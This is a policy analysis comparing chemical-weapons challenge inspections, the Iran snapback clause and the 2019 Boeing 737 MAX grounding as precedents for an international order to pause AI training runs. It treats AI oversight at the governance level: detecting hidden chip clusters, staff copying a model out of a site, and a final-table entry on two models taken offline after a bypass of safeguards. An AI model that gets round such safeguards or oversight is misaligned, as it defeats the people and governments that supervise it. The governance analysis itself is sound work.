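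Suppose Norway suspects that an undeclared plant in Argentina is making nerve agent. At noon on Monday, it sends an inspection request to the Director-General and the Council. The Director-General must acknowledge the request within an hour and pass it to Argentina, with the location of the site, at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country. If they could travel that quickly, they could land at midnight. Argentina could then take all the time the annex allows.

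| Hours after landing | Latest time | What must have happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Tuesday noon | Argentina has begun recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | Tuesday midnight | Argentina has accepted Norway's perimeter or proposed another |
| 36 | Wednesday noon | The inspectors have reached the perimeter |
| 108 | Saturday noon | The inspectors have access to the site |
| 192 | Tuesday midnight of the next week | The inspection has ended, unless Argentina agrees to extend it |

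Most of the delay comes from arguing about the perimeter, the line around the site that the inspectors may watch. Argentina can propose a wider line than Norway requested. If negotiations don't produce an agreement within 72 hours after the inspectors reach the wider line, Argentina's version stands. Argentina must let the inspectors inside by hour 108 whether or not there is an agreement.

Norway would therefore wait about five days for access, plus any extra travel time. The wait is much shorter for most declared plants, because inspectors must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of landing and enter after a briefing of at most three hours. An AI agreement with a register of chip clusters could use the shorter timetable for registered sites, but a secret project would be at an unregistered site.

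Reaching a finding takes longer than getting access. The inspectors must give the Director-General a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their offices, and the final report is due 30 days after the inspection. The Council decides whether Argentina has broken the convention only after the final report. If everyone used all the time allowed, more than five weeks would pass between Norway's demand and that report.

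### Votes to stop an inspection

The Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours of receiving Norway's request, but only if three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the convention. Norway and Argentina cannot take part in the decision. If both sit on the Council, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of them oppose stopping it, abstain or cannot be reached in time. The inspectors keep preparing while the Council deliberates.

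The MIRI draft has the opposite default, because the United States or China can prevent an inspection of its own site by doing nothing. Under the convention, the suspected state has no vote, and the inspection goes ahead if the other members do nothing. Scher and colleagues' methods for finding undeclared chips include challenge inspections, supply-chain tracking and monitoring of power consumption. The other methods can raise suspicion of a hidden cluster, but confirming it may require an inspection that the owner's government wants to prevent.

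If the convention's voting rule applied to a council of two, neither China nor the United States could vote on a Chinese demand to inspect a site in Nevada, so nobody could block it. Every demand between the two would succeed, up to the MIRI draft's limit of 20 inspections a year in each country. Each government could reliably inspect the other's data centres, but could also use inspections to harass its rival or look for commercial secrets.

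The convention deals with such abuse mainly after the inspection, when the Council examines whether the requesting state acted improperly and should pay part of the cost. A great power could easily afford that. But investigating motives beforehand would also delay genuine requests, and five days is already a long wait when the inspection concerns a training run. An AI agreement might be better protected by letting a few states without frontier laboratories vote, within the same 12-hour limit, on whether to stop an inspection.

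### What the inspectors may see

A host that admits inspectors to a site can still protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, under a procedure called managed access. It can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computer systems and limit what inspectors test for in their samples. It must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is harmless.

These precautions make sense at a chemical plant, where a sample from a pipe may reveal a nerve agent even if the computers are logged off. At a data centre, the computers would hold most of the evidence. If the operator logged them off, inspectors might be able to count the chips but not learn what they had been used for. An AI agreement would need a different form of managed access, perhaps one in which approved software checked the code and training records without showing them to a rival's engineers.

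Securing the perimeter would also be less useful at an AI site. Chemical inspectors may examine vehicles leaving a site, but not people or their private cars. An employee could carry out a copy of a model on a drive or, more easily, send it over the network. The MIRI draft would at least allow officials to search people who leave.

The operator also does not have to stop work, because the annex says that exit monitoring must not unreasonably hamper or delay the plant's normal operation. If the same rule applied to a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, the cluster could perform about 4.3 × 10^24 operations in the five days between a demand and access, more than four times the MIRI limit for a training run. A fast inspection would therefore not halt the run unless the agreement also required a provisional pause.

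Domestic law can also weaken the duty. The American statute that implements the convention allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The convention lets a host protect national security through managed access but gives it no general right to refuse inspectors. If the United States relied on the statute to refuse an inspection, it would presumably be violating the convention, but the inspectors would still be kept out.

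### Why nobody has demanded one

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have made many accusations without requesting a challenge inspection. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no state requested one between 1997 and July 2025, and no later request has become public. The convention has a related procedure for investigating alleged use of chemical weapons, which no state had requested either.

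One explanation the Director-General gives is that the drafters had a different security and political environment in mind. Over the past decade, members have instead asked the OPCW's permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, for specially arranged missions in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Several of these governments invited the inspectors because they believed somebody had attacked people on their territory. The United Kingdom did so after the Novichok poisonings of 2018, so no other member needed to challenge it.

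A challenge is riskier for the government that makes it. That government must give its reasons, which may expose an intelligence source, and it will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. The accused state can demand an inspection in return. The United States has accused other members of breaking the convention, and Cuba has accused the United States of breaking it at Guantanamo Bay, but neither has requested a challenge inspection.

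Syria offered perhaps the clearest opportunity for a challenge inspection. On 14 April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites in response to a chemical attack in Douma a week earlier. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead, and questions the choice of one of the targets. The convention's deadlines allowed just enough time. If they had made the request at noon on 8 April and inspectors had landed twelve hours later, Syria would have had to admit them by noon on 13 April, the day before the strikes.

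An OPCW team went to Syria that month at the Syrian government's invitation. It was in Damascus by mid-April but did not reach its first site in Douma until 21 April, after Syrian and Russian officials raised security concerns. The delay was longer than the 108 hours the annex would have allowed, although a treaty deadline would not have made the route any safer. The three governments may also have doubted that inspectors would find useful evidence at sites Syria had had several days to clean.

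OPCW staff cannot demand an inspection on behalf of a reluctant government. The Director-General told the Council in October 2025 that the Secretariat cannot start an investigation itself, even when allegations are credible (OPCW, 2025). The usefulness of the right to demand an inspection therefore depends on whether a member is willing to accuse another publicly. The United Kingdom was willing in November 2026, when the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* called Russia the gravest threat to the convention. But the next step the United Kingdom requested was for the OPCW to identify those responsible for using toxic chemicals in Ukraine.

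The 12 hours' notice may also be impractical in some countries. Members have to provide inspectors with visas and designate the airports they may use, and many have not done so.

| Standing arrangement, May 2025 | Members that had made it | Members that had not, or only partly |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year visas issued or promised, or no visa needed | 144 | 49 |
| Points of entry designated | 142 | 51 |
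| Radio frequencies, or a quick way to obtain them | 86 | 107 |

Inspectors who arrive on time may still be delayed at passport control. Money could also become a problem. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reports that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. An AI inspectorate would need visas, flights, equipment and staff ready before anyone suspects a violation.

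The clause may have worked by deterrence, since a government planning a secret plant has to consider that inspectors could be inside within a week. But a clause that deters violations is hard to distinguish from one that everybody ignores, and the longer it goes unused, the more a first request looks like a hostile act. An AI agreement could avoid that stigma by requiring a few inspections each year, whether or not anyone suspected a violation.

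### Deadlines for answering questions

Members have been more willing to use the convention's milder procedure, which gives a state 10 days to answer another's concern. In October 2021, 45 members used it to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia replied within the deadline, but largely with questions of its own, and the 45 members learned little from the reply.

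A state can also send its question through the Council, which must forward it within 24 hours. The state being questioned has 10 days from receipt to answer, and the Council has another 24 hours to pass on the answer. If the matter remains unresolved 60 days after the request, the state that asked may request a special session of all members.

France and at least one other state made a joint request through the Council on 5 March 2026. OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records that France wrote to the Council about it again on 4 May, 60 days later. The timing suggests that the question had not been settled in the first 10 days.

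The MIRI draft's shorter deadlines would not prevent evasive replies either. A deadline is more useful if an unsatisfactory answer has an automatic consequence, such as an inspection, that the asking state can obtain without the accused state's agreement.

### The Iran agreement's consultation stages

The Iran nuclear agreement, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, has such a consequence. In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU to limit its nuclear programme. In return, the other parties lifted many of their sanctions, and the UN Security Council ended its own. The Council put the arrangement into effect through Resolution 2231, which all 15 members supported.

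A participant that thought another was breaking the agreement had to go through several stages before it could bring back the UN sanctions.

| Stage | Days allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A Joint Commission of all the participants considers the complaint | 15 | 15 |
| Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board, or both consider it | 15 | 30 |
| The Joint Commission considers the board's opinion | 5 | 35 |
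| The Security Council can vote to keep the sanctions lifted | 30 | 65 |

The first two stages could be extended only if every member of the Joint Commission agreed, so Iran could not prolong them alone. The advisory board's opinion was non-binding. After 35 days, a complaining state that was still dissatisfied could decide for itself that the breach amounted to "significant non-performance" and notify the Security Council.

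The agreement also set deadlines for inspecting undeclared places. If Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, could not agree on access within 14 days, the Joint Commission had seven days to recommend a solution. Iran then had three days to carry it out. Five of the Commission's eight members could adopt a recommendation, so Iran, Russia and China together could not block one.

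That majority depended on who remained in the agreement. The United States, the three European countries and the EU together had exactly the five votes needed. When President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, the remaining four could no longer reach five without Iran, Russia or China. An AI agreement that replaced vetoes with majority voting could have the same problem if a single member left.

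### A vote to keep sanctions lifted

A Security Council resolution needs nine of 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. The veto normally protects a country from sanctions. If France proposed new sanctions on Iran, Russia could block them.

Under Resolution 2231, the Council would respond to a complaint by voting on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, rather than on whether to restore them. If that resolution failed, because of a veto or too few votes, the old sanctions returned at the end of the thirtieth day after the complaint. France could therefore restore sanctions by vetoing the resolution, and Russia could not use its veto to stop them from returning. JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel* confirms that this was the purpose of the clause.

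The same reversal separates the convention's challenge inspections from those in the MIRI draft.

| Measure | Question put to the vote | Votes needed | If the vote fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI inspection | Should the inspection start? | Both Council members | No inspection |
| Chemical weapons inspection | Should the inspection stop? | 31 of 41 | The inspection goes ahead |
| Ordinary UN sanctions | Should sanctions start? | 9 of 15 and no veto | No sanctions |
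| UN sanctions under snapback | Should sanctions stay lifted? | 9 of 15 and no veto | Sanctions return |

Governments gave up less than it might seem when they accepted snapback. Russia and China kept their vetoes in every other matter and did not expect to face complaints or sanctions themselves. Iran accepted a severe penalty because it wanted immediate relief from sanctions. A clause that let China halt work at American AI laboratories, or the United States halt work at Chinese ones, would require each government to accept the same risk for its own industry.

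Snapback was also an all-or-nothing penalty. A complaint about one violation would restore six old Security Council resolutions at once, and Iran had said it would then consider itself free to stop complying. Once a participant had used the clause, it could not threaten to use it again. An AI agreement might do better with smaller penalties that can be reimposed separately, restricting new training runs first and chip exports only after a more serious breach.

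### Thirty days in 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) opened the consultation process in January 2020. Iran had been exceeding the agreement's limits since the previous year, after the American withdrawal. The participants agreed that the dispute needed more time. Because they could extend the deadlines, the deadlines did not force a decision, and more than five and a half years passed before the E3 notified the Security Council.

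Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October 2025, and the snapback clause would expire with it. The E3 therefore had to give notice by mid-September for the 30-day period to end before then.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since notice |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August | The E3 notify the Security Council of significant non-performance | 0 |
| 19 September | A resolution to keep sanctions lifted fails, with 4 votes for, 9 against and 2 abstentions | 22 |
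| 26 September | A Russian and Chinese proposal to delay by six months fails by the same numbers | 29 |
| 27 September | UN sanctions return, at 8 p.m. in New York | 30 |
| 29 September | The EU restores its own suspended sanctions | 32 |
| 18 October | The original expiry date of Resolution 2231 | 51 |

South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, submitted the first of the two resolutions. SGGP's *HĐBA LHQ bác bỏ nghị quyết ngăn tái áp đặt trừng phạt* reports that only China, Russia, Pakistan and Algeria supported it, giving it four of the nine votes it needed. It therefore failed without a veto, though France, Britain and the United States could each have used one.

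The deadline gave the E3 some leverage during those 30 days. They offered a delay of up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Egypt brokered an agreement between Iran and the IAEA, which Iran's foreign minister presented as covering inspections of all the country's nuclear sites. The E3 did not think this was enough. Iran declared the agreement void in November, after the sanctions had returned.

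The EU's speed is more encouraging. It restored a ban on Iranian crude oil and froze assets of Iran's central bank on the Monday after the UN sanctions returned. When it lifted the sanctions in 2016, it suspended part of the legislation instead of repealing it, so officials did not have to design a new system. Japan and the Netherlands took months to put their chip controls in place. The comparison favours the EU because it had years to prepare, but an agreement made in advance can require such preparation.

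A 30-day deadline would still be slow for AI. In that time, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents running at full speed could perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations, roughly 260 times the MIRI limit. Negotiators could shorten the period to 24 hours, since the legal mechanism does not depend on its length. That would leave almost no time to settle a misunderstanding, so the penalty should be easy to reverse, as a training pause is.

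### The failed American attempt of 2020

The United States had tried to use the same clause five years earlier, on 20 August 2020, when Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Security Council that Iran was in significant non-performance. Trump had withdrawn the United States from the agreement more than two years before that, in a memorandum whose title included the words "Ceasing U.S. Participation".

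The American lawyers argued that the United States could still complain after leaving the agreement, because Resolution 2231 listed it among the participants entitled to do so and nobody had amended the list. Most of the Security Council answered that a state which had left the agreement could not use a right reserved for its participants. Thirteen of the 15 members, including Britain, France and Germany, objected to the American notice. Indonesia, which held the presidency, declined to put a resolution to the vote.

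When the 30 days ended, the United States announced that the sanctions had returned. Other governments did not act on this claim, and the Biden administration withdrew it in February 2021.

The clause had the same text in 2020 and 2025, but its effect differed because most Council members accepted that the E3 were participants and denied that the United States was. A clause may be automatic once validly triggered, but governments still have to agree on whether that has happened. An AI agreement should state who may trigger a halt, whether a member loses that right by leaving or by breaking the rules itself, and who decides a dispute about it. That decision also needs a deadline, because a government could otherwise use the dispute to avoid all the other deadlines in the agreement.

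### Sanctions without a monitor

Russia and China raised such a dispute in 2025 too, arguing that the E3 had not properly completed the consultation stages and were themselves failing to honour the agreement. Both governments therefore hold that the UN sanctions never returned and that Resolution 2231 expired on schedule on 18 October.

The disagreement continued after that date. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) quotes the Russian delegation's view that the Council had finished with the Iranian nuclear issue and removed it from its agenda. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate* gives the British position that the sanctions remain "fully in force" and bind every UN member. No court has settled the question, so each government acts on its own interpretation.

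Many governments have sided with Britain. On the first anniversary of the sanctions' return, the United States and more than 35 other countries pledged to apply the six restored resolutions, according to the Iranian agency Mehr News. They promised to prevent transfers of arms and nuclear equipment to Iran, share information quickly and review their own laws where necessary. The signatories included Japan and most EU states, as well as Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which have large shipping registries. Such broad support can make sanctions expensive for Iran even if China and Russia ignore them.

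Enforcing the sanctions through the UN has been much harder. Snapback restored a sanctions committee and authorised a panel of independent experts to report violations, but Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that the Council never approved the experts the Secretary-General proposed. China and Russia rejected eight candidates in April 2026, according to diplomats cited in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). The committee could not work because the Council's members had not agreed on a chair.

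Russia and China opposed a push to revive the UN's Iran sanctions committee (Massoud, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 10 September). The push came just after the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council, its first such referral in 20 years. A week later, the United States asked the Council to extend the expert panel's mandate for another year. Eleven members voted in favour, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed the extension.

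This was an ordinary resolution, so any permanent member could veto it. Resolution 2231 had reversed the default only for the prohibitions, which came back without a new vote. Monitoring still depended on appointments and renewals that Russia and China could block. If an AI agreement protected a stop order from vetoes but required consensus to appoint inspectors each year, a single member could block the appointments and leave no one to check compliance.

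The United States wants to replace the panel with one outside the Security Council. In a General Assembly debate on 1 October, its ambassador, Mike Waltz, said, "Blocking UN monitors must not block scrutiny", according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). He did not explain how the new panel would work. Western governments and their partners set up a similar team for North Korea after Russia ended the UN's monitoring there in 2024. Such a team can publish evidence, but governments that reject the sanctions are unlikely to give it any.

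Waltz also accused Russia of sending fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles to Iran in late 2025, after the sanctions had returned. If he is right, a permanent member of the Security Council broke the restored arms embargo within months. There is no independent panel to investigate the claim, so other governments have to judge it from American intelligence and Russian denials.

### Faster decisions without assured compliance

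Snapback reimposed the sanctions in 30 days. The Security Council would probably never have imposed them through an ordinary proposal, because Russia and China opposed them throughout and could have vetoed it. Agreeing in advance therefore probably did more than save time. The EU then completed its domestic legal order in two more days because it had kept old legislation ready.

The restored resolutions require Iran to suspend all uranium enrichment and allow verification by the IAEA. The British government says that Iran has kept inspectors out of important facilities and that nobody can confirm where its enriched uranium is. The last known stockpile included 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, close to the 90% used in weapons. Under the 2015 agreement, Iran had promised to keep no more than 300 kilograms, enriched to at most 3.67%.

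The snapback clause is not to blame for all of this. Inspectors lost track of the stockpile when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, before the E3 gave notice. The United States and Iran have been at war since 28 February 2026. In Tehran Times' *Iran calls on US to end aggression, lift maritime blockade*, Iran's deputy ambassador to the UN says attacks during earlier rounds of negotiations destroyed Iran's trust in American promises. Iran might have cooperated more in peacetime, or it might still have expelled inspectors in response to the sanctions.

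The challenge inspection could give one state an answer about a suspicious site within days, without a long argument over whether to send inspectors, but it does not require the host to stop the suspected activity. No government determined to keep inspectors out has yet tested the rule's 108-hour legal limit.

The MIRI draft could borrow the reversed vote by making a pause last until both the United States and China voted to lift it. An American objection could then no longer end a pause at an American laboratory, but American officials would still have to make the laboratory obey. If they refused, China would know within hours that the agreement had failed, but it would have no power to switch off the machines, just as Britain has no power to find Iran's uranium.

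## The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019

In March 2019 dozens of governments grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, forbidding it to fly, within days of one another, though they had not promised to act together. On 10 March a 737 MAX 8 flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Another MAX 8, flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air, had crashed the previous October, killing 189. By the end of 13 March, regulators in about 75 countries had grounded the plane. By contrast, Japan and the Netherlands, which also had no duty to follow, took most of a year to copy the American chip controls. If governments will copy an urgent stop within three days without being required to, an AI agreement may not need a mirroring duty.

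### Who acted when

China was the first to ground the aircraft, deciding within 20 hours of the crash, according to Zhou and Lu in *China’s ‘zero tolerance’ attitude means grounding troubled Boeing 737 Max 8*. Chinese airlines had until 18:00 Beijing time on 11 March to stop flying their 96 MAX aircraft, about a quarter of the world's MAX fleet. Indonesia followed nine hours after China. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) suspended flights from 19:00 UTC on 12 March, about 61 hours after the crash. Canada grounded the aircraft after about 82 hours, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did so later the same afternoon.

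| Date | Among those acting | New countries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | China, Indonesia, Mongolia | 3 | 3 |
| 12 March | EASA's 32 countries, Australia, India, Singapore | 42 | 45 |
| 13 March | Canada, United States, Brazil, New Zealand | 31 | 76 |
| 14–18 March | Japan, Russia, Mexico, Argentina | 20 | 96 |

The totals are approximate, because some regulators grounded their own airlines first and closed their airspace later, but they fit the reports of the time. WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash* reported that Canada joined some 40 other countries in grounding the aircraft, and that the American order came hours later. The American regulator was therefore the last of the large Western regulators to act, but not the last in the world. By 18 March all 387 aircraft were out of service.

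### Powers the regulators already had

Under the *Convention between the United States of America and other governments* (1944), usually called the Chicago Convention, every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over its airspace. A regulator can therefore ground its own country's airlines and keep foreign ones out.

The American order, the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), prohibited American airlines from flying the MAX anywhere and everyone else from flying it in the United States. A statute already let the head of the FAA issue emergency orders that took effect at once. An airline that disobeyed could lose its operating certificate.

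EASA grounded European aircraft with one document and used another, *Boeing 737-8 MAX and 737-9 MAX* (2019), to bar foreign airlines from flying the MAX commercially into, within or out of the EU. It issued the second document without the full consultation that normally comes first. The Canadian ban also covered aircraft only passing overhead, according to Transport Canada's *Minister Garneau statement regarding restricting airspace to Boeing 737 MAX* (2019).

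Because these powers already existed, the domestic grounding order took only hours to issue. Airlines complied nearly as quickly. The FAA let about 30 aircraft already in the air continue to their next landing. In Europe, a Norwegian flight bound for Israel returned to Stockholm, and two Turkish Airlines flights to Britain turned around.

Each ban also affected airlines from other countries. An international flight needs permission at both ends, so once Europe had closed its airspace to the MAX, American and Canadian airlines could no longer fly it there, even if their own governments allowed it. Each new ban made the aircraft less useful to airlines in the countries that had not yet grounded it. An AI training run doesn't need a second country's permission unless it uses data centres or rented chips there.

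### Agreements that recognised permissions

The many international agreements on aviation safety mostly require states to accept one another's approvals. Article 33 of the Chicago Convention requires states to recognise certificates of airworthiness from the country where an aircraft is registered, provided that country's requirements meet the international minimum (quoted by Sofema Aviation Services). According to a circular by ICAO (2011), the UN's civil aviation agency, the country of registration also decides whether the aircraft remains fit to fly.

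The FAA's 2008 *Agreement Between the United States of America and the European Community* went further. Each side accepts the other's findings that a design meets the agreed standards, and each must provide timely information about accidents on request. But Article 15 leaves both free to take "all appropriate and immediate measures" to protect safety. A side that does so must inform the other within 15 days, and the other need not act in response.

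If anything, recognition of the American approval favoured keeping the MAX in the air. On 11 March, the day China grounded the aircraft, the FAA told other regulators in *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019) that it had no data from which to draw conclusions or take action. The American approval was still valid, and EASA could ground the aircraft the next day only because the 2008 agreement let safety measures override recognition.

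A mirroring duty would have needed a rule for whose decision triggered it. If a grounding by any country had been enough, every country would have had to ground the aircraft on 11 March, two days before the United States did. But any government could then have grounded a competitor's aircraft worldwide. If only the regulator of the country that designed the aircraft could trigger the duty, it would have begun on 13 March, when about 45 countries had already acted on their own. An AI agreement would have the same weakness if its duty applied only after a laboratory's home government acted.

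### Different standards of evidence

Nobody yet knew why the Ethiopian aircraft had crashed. The Chinese regulator said the two accidents had "some degree of similarity" because both aircraft were newly delivered and had crashed during take-off (DW's *China orders grounding of all Boeing 737 MAX 8 planes* (2019)). EASA could not exclude a shared cause. Thailand grounded the MAX 9, a larger version that had not crashed, because neither Boeing nor the United States had shown how they would keep it safe (Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand's *CAAT temporarily suspends the operations of 737 Max 9* (2019)). These regulators considered doubt a sufficient reason to ground the aircraft, while the FAA and Transport Canada first wanted evidence that the crashes were linked.

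Canada obtained that evidence largely by luck. On 11 March its transport minister, Marc Garneau, said he would board a MAX 8 "without hesitation", as National Observer reported. The next day a senior official wrote, "Need facts to act and we have no facts," in an internal email reported in Global News' *Canada grounded Boeing MAX-8s after chance encounter led to new data*. Meanwhile, two employees of Canada's air traffic control company heard at a conference in Europe that Aireon, which tracks aircraft by satellite, had useful data. They put Aireon in touch with Transport Canada.

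The data arrived at about 6 a.m. on 13 March. By 6:48 an official had compared the flight paths of the two aircraft and found similarities, and about five hours later Garneau closed Canadian airspace to the MAX. He stressed that the similarities were not conclusive. The Canadian employees had understood that EASA acted on the same data, although EASA did not mention any data in its directive.

The FAA also used refined satellite data, along with wreckage showing how the crew or the aircraft's systems had set the controls just after take-off. In its order, the FAA still reported only "some similarities" that warranted further investigation. Investigators later linked both crashes to MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when a faulty sensor gave wrong readings.

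Canada might have acted a day or two sooner if someone had been obliged to send it the tracking data without being asked. Under the 2008 agreement, the parties share information on request, but officials cannot request data they do not know exists. An AI agreement could require a government to pass on test results and incident logs automatically. Each recipient could still decide how to respond, so states might accept this more readily than a duty to halt.

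### The home regulator's delay

The US Transportation Department's inspector general later found that some FAA engineers in Seattle had recommended grounding the aircraft earlier, while the investigation continued. One engineer's preliminary estimate implied a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days if nothing changed, according to The Independent. At a constant rate, that is about a 1.4% chance in any three days. Managers never reviewed the estimate, because it was unfinished and lacked detailed flight data.

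Wallace reports that other data suggested the two crashes did not involve the same system, so the managers had mixed evidence. They also followed the agency's usual way of assessing risk after an accident, according to HSToday. A regulator whose procedure requires proof before a stop can apparently follow that procedure and still act days after its foreign counterparts.

The FAA also had more at stake than most regulators, because it had approved the design and Boeing was a leading American manufacturer. Boeing's chief executive had personally assured President Trump that the aircraft was safe. The inspector general's findings do not show that any of this caused the delay, but a government deciding whether to halt its own leading AI laboratory would be under similar pressure. On 13 March Boeing itself recommended a worldwide suspension, as Air Transport World reported, so the FAA did not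 have to overrule the company.

A home regulator can act quickly when the failure is obvious. After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in January 2024, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft "within hours", in the words of its administrator. The hole in the aircraft made the failure hard to dispute, and criticism of the FAA in 2019 may have made officials less willing to wait.

### Return to service over 26 months

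Regulators that had stopped the MAX within three days of one another let it fly again at very different times.

| Regulator | Grounding | Return to service | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 | 20 |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | January 2021 | 22 |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | January 2021 | 22 |
| China | 11 March 2019 | 13 January 2023 | 46 |

The date for China marks the first commercial flight by a Chinese airline. The Chinese regulator had approved the design changes in December 2021. In 2019 it had promised to let flights resume after confirming effective safety measures with the FAA and Boeing, according to Yicai Global's *China Has No Timetable to Resume Boeing 737-8 Operations*. The promise set no test or deadline, so nobody could show that China was late. The pandemic had reduced Chinese airlines' need for aircraft, and poor relations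 with Washington may also have prolonged the wait.

Canada's review shows why even close partners did not resume flights together. Canada had accepted the FAA's original approval of the MAX, but a month after the grounding, Transport Minister Marc Garneau announced that his department would certify Boeing's software changes itself. Canadian officials conducted their own flight tests in August 2020 and validated the changes in December. Transport Canada (2020) said that in January 2021 it would require the new design and crew training, allow training flights, and only then lift the restriction on commercial flights. Technical cooperation continued throughout, but each country's authority made its own decision. The FAA reported in *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020) that it had worked with numerous foreign authorities.

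The bans differed even while they lasted. EASA exempted flights without passengers, so in June 2019 Norwegian tried to move an empty MAX from Málaga to Stockholm. Germany refused to let it through, and it landed in France.

The grounding also lasted far longer than the FAA had predicted. In its notice of 11 March 2019, the agency expected to require Boeing's software changes no later than April, but it lifted its grounding order 19 months after April. The grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to Shepardson. A government that joins an AI pause while waiting for a technical fix could be just as wrong about how long the pause will last.

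China could keep the MAX grounded for two years after the United States lifted its own grounding without any loss of safety. But a country that kept its AI laboratories paused for two years after a rival resumed could fall far behind and remain exposed to whatever the rival built. It would probably resume soon after the rival did, whether or not it was ready. The least cautious government would then decide when the pause ended for everyone, unless the parties had agreed on a shared condition for restarting.

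### Why copying was easy

A country that grounded the MAX removed nearly all the risk of a MAX crash on its own territory, even if every other country kept flying it. A country that stops AI development on its own reduces its risk by much less. Suppose two countries each have one project with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that would harm both of them, and the two risks are independent. If one country stops, the total risk falls only from 19% to 10%, and that country gives up whatever its project might have earned. The risk falls to zero only if both stop, so each has a reason to want a commitment from the other before stopping.

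Most countries also lost little by grounding the MAX. Only one airline, Fiji Airways, flew it to New Zealand, and its next flight there was not until the following afternoon (New Zealand’s Civil Aviation Authority (2019)). Airlines with larger fleets could put some passengers on other aircraft. China's decision was more expensive because it had 96 of the aircraft to ground, but they were foreign-made.

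The most important difference from a mirroring duty may be that, apart from the United States, the governments that followed China were banning another country's aircraft. EASA did not ask Airbus, Boeing's European competitor, to stop anything. Even the FAA's order covered only flying, and Boeing kept building the MAX for most of 2019 and parked the new aircraft at airfields. The nearest AI equivalent would be for many countries to block an American model from their markets while training continued everywhere, including in their own laboratories. Governments might well block a foreign model without a treaty, but they would find it much harder to halt their own laboratories.

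The crash was also obvious and plainly serious, whereas Australia did not learn of the intrusion into its health portal for 84 days. Other governments cannot copy a decision to stop if they do not know what prompted it.

The MAX precedent fits AI products whose harm falls mainly on the people who use them. If a chatbot gave patients dangerous medical advice, one country could block it and immediately protect its own citizens, and others could follow once persuaded. A treaty could help them share the evidence, but they would not need a duty to copy the ban. The case for such a duty is much stronger when a model trained in one country could cause damage in all the others.

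## How fast an AI stop order could cross a border

The regulators that grounded the 737 MAX did so in three days, without needing a treaty. An AI agreement would have to stop a project just as quickly, even though the host country might want to keep it. The table compares thirteen arrangements. "Tested" means someone has used the mechanism against a real target, "unused" means the rule is in force but has no publicly known use, and "draft" means it is only a proposal.

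| Case | Status | Trigger | Deadline | Default outcome | Who can block | Who carries it out | Time achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls, 2022–23 | Tested, no agreement | New US rules | None | Sales continue | Each foreign government | Exporters | 289 and 329 days |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Tested, no agreement | Second fatal crash | None | Aircraft keep flying | Each regulator, for its own country | Airlines | 3 days for about 75 countries |
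| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Tested, one country | Bypass of safeguards | Reportedly 90 minutes | Models stay online | No foreign government | Anthropic | "Overnight", by one press account |
| EU orders against terrorist content | Tested | National removal order | 1 hour | Order stands | Host authority, within 72 hours | Company | Not published |
| European Arrest Warrant | Tested | Foreign court's warrant | 60 days from arrest | Case stays open | Receiving court, on narrow grounds | Police | 20 days with consent, 60 without (2023) |
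| UN snapback on Iran, 2025 | Tested | Notice of a serious breach | 30 days | Sanctions return | Nine Council members, if nobody vetoes | UN members | 30 days, plus 2 for the EU |
| Deemed consent at sea (Mongolia, 2007) | Unused | Reasonable suspicion | 2 hours | Boarding may go ahead | Flag state, by refusing in time | Requesting navy | None known |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Unused | A member's demand | About 5 days | Inspection goes ahead | 31 of 41 Council members | Inspectors, with the host's help | None |
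| EU AI Act, Article 79 | Unused | National ban | 3 months, or 30 days | Ban extends to all members | European Commission | National authorities | None known |
| MIRI pause order | Draft | "Worrisome" behaviour during a run | None | Pause stands | United States or China | Host government | None |
| Compute-cap treaty | Draft | Run above 10^24 FLOP | None | Run continues | Host government, by denying the trigger | Host government | None |
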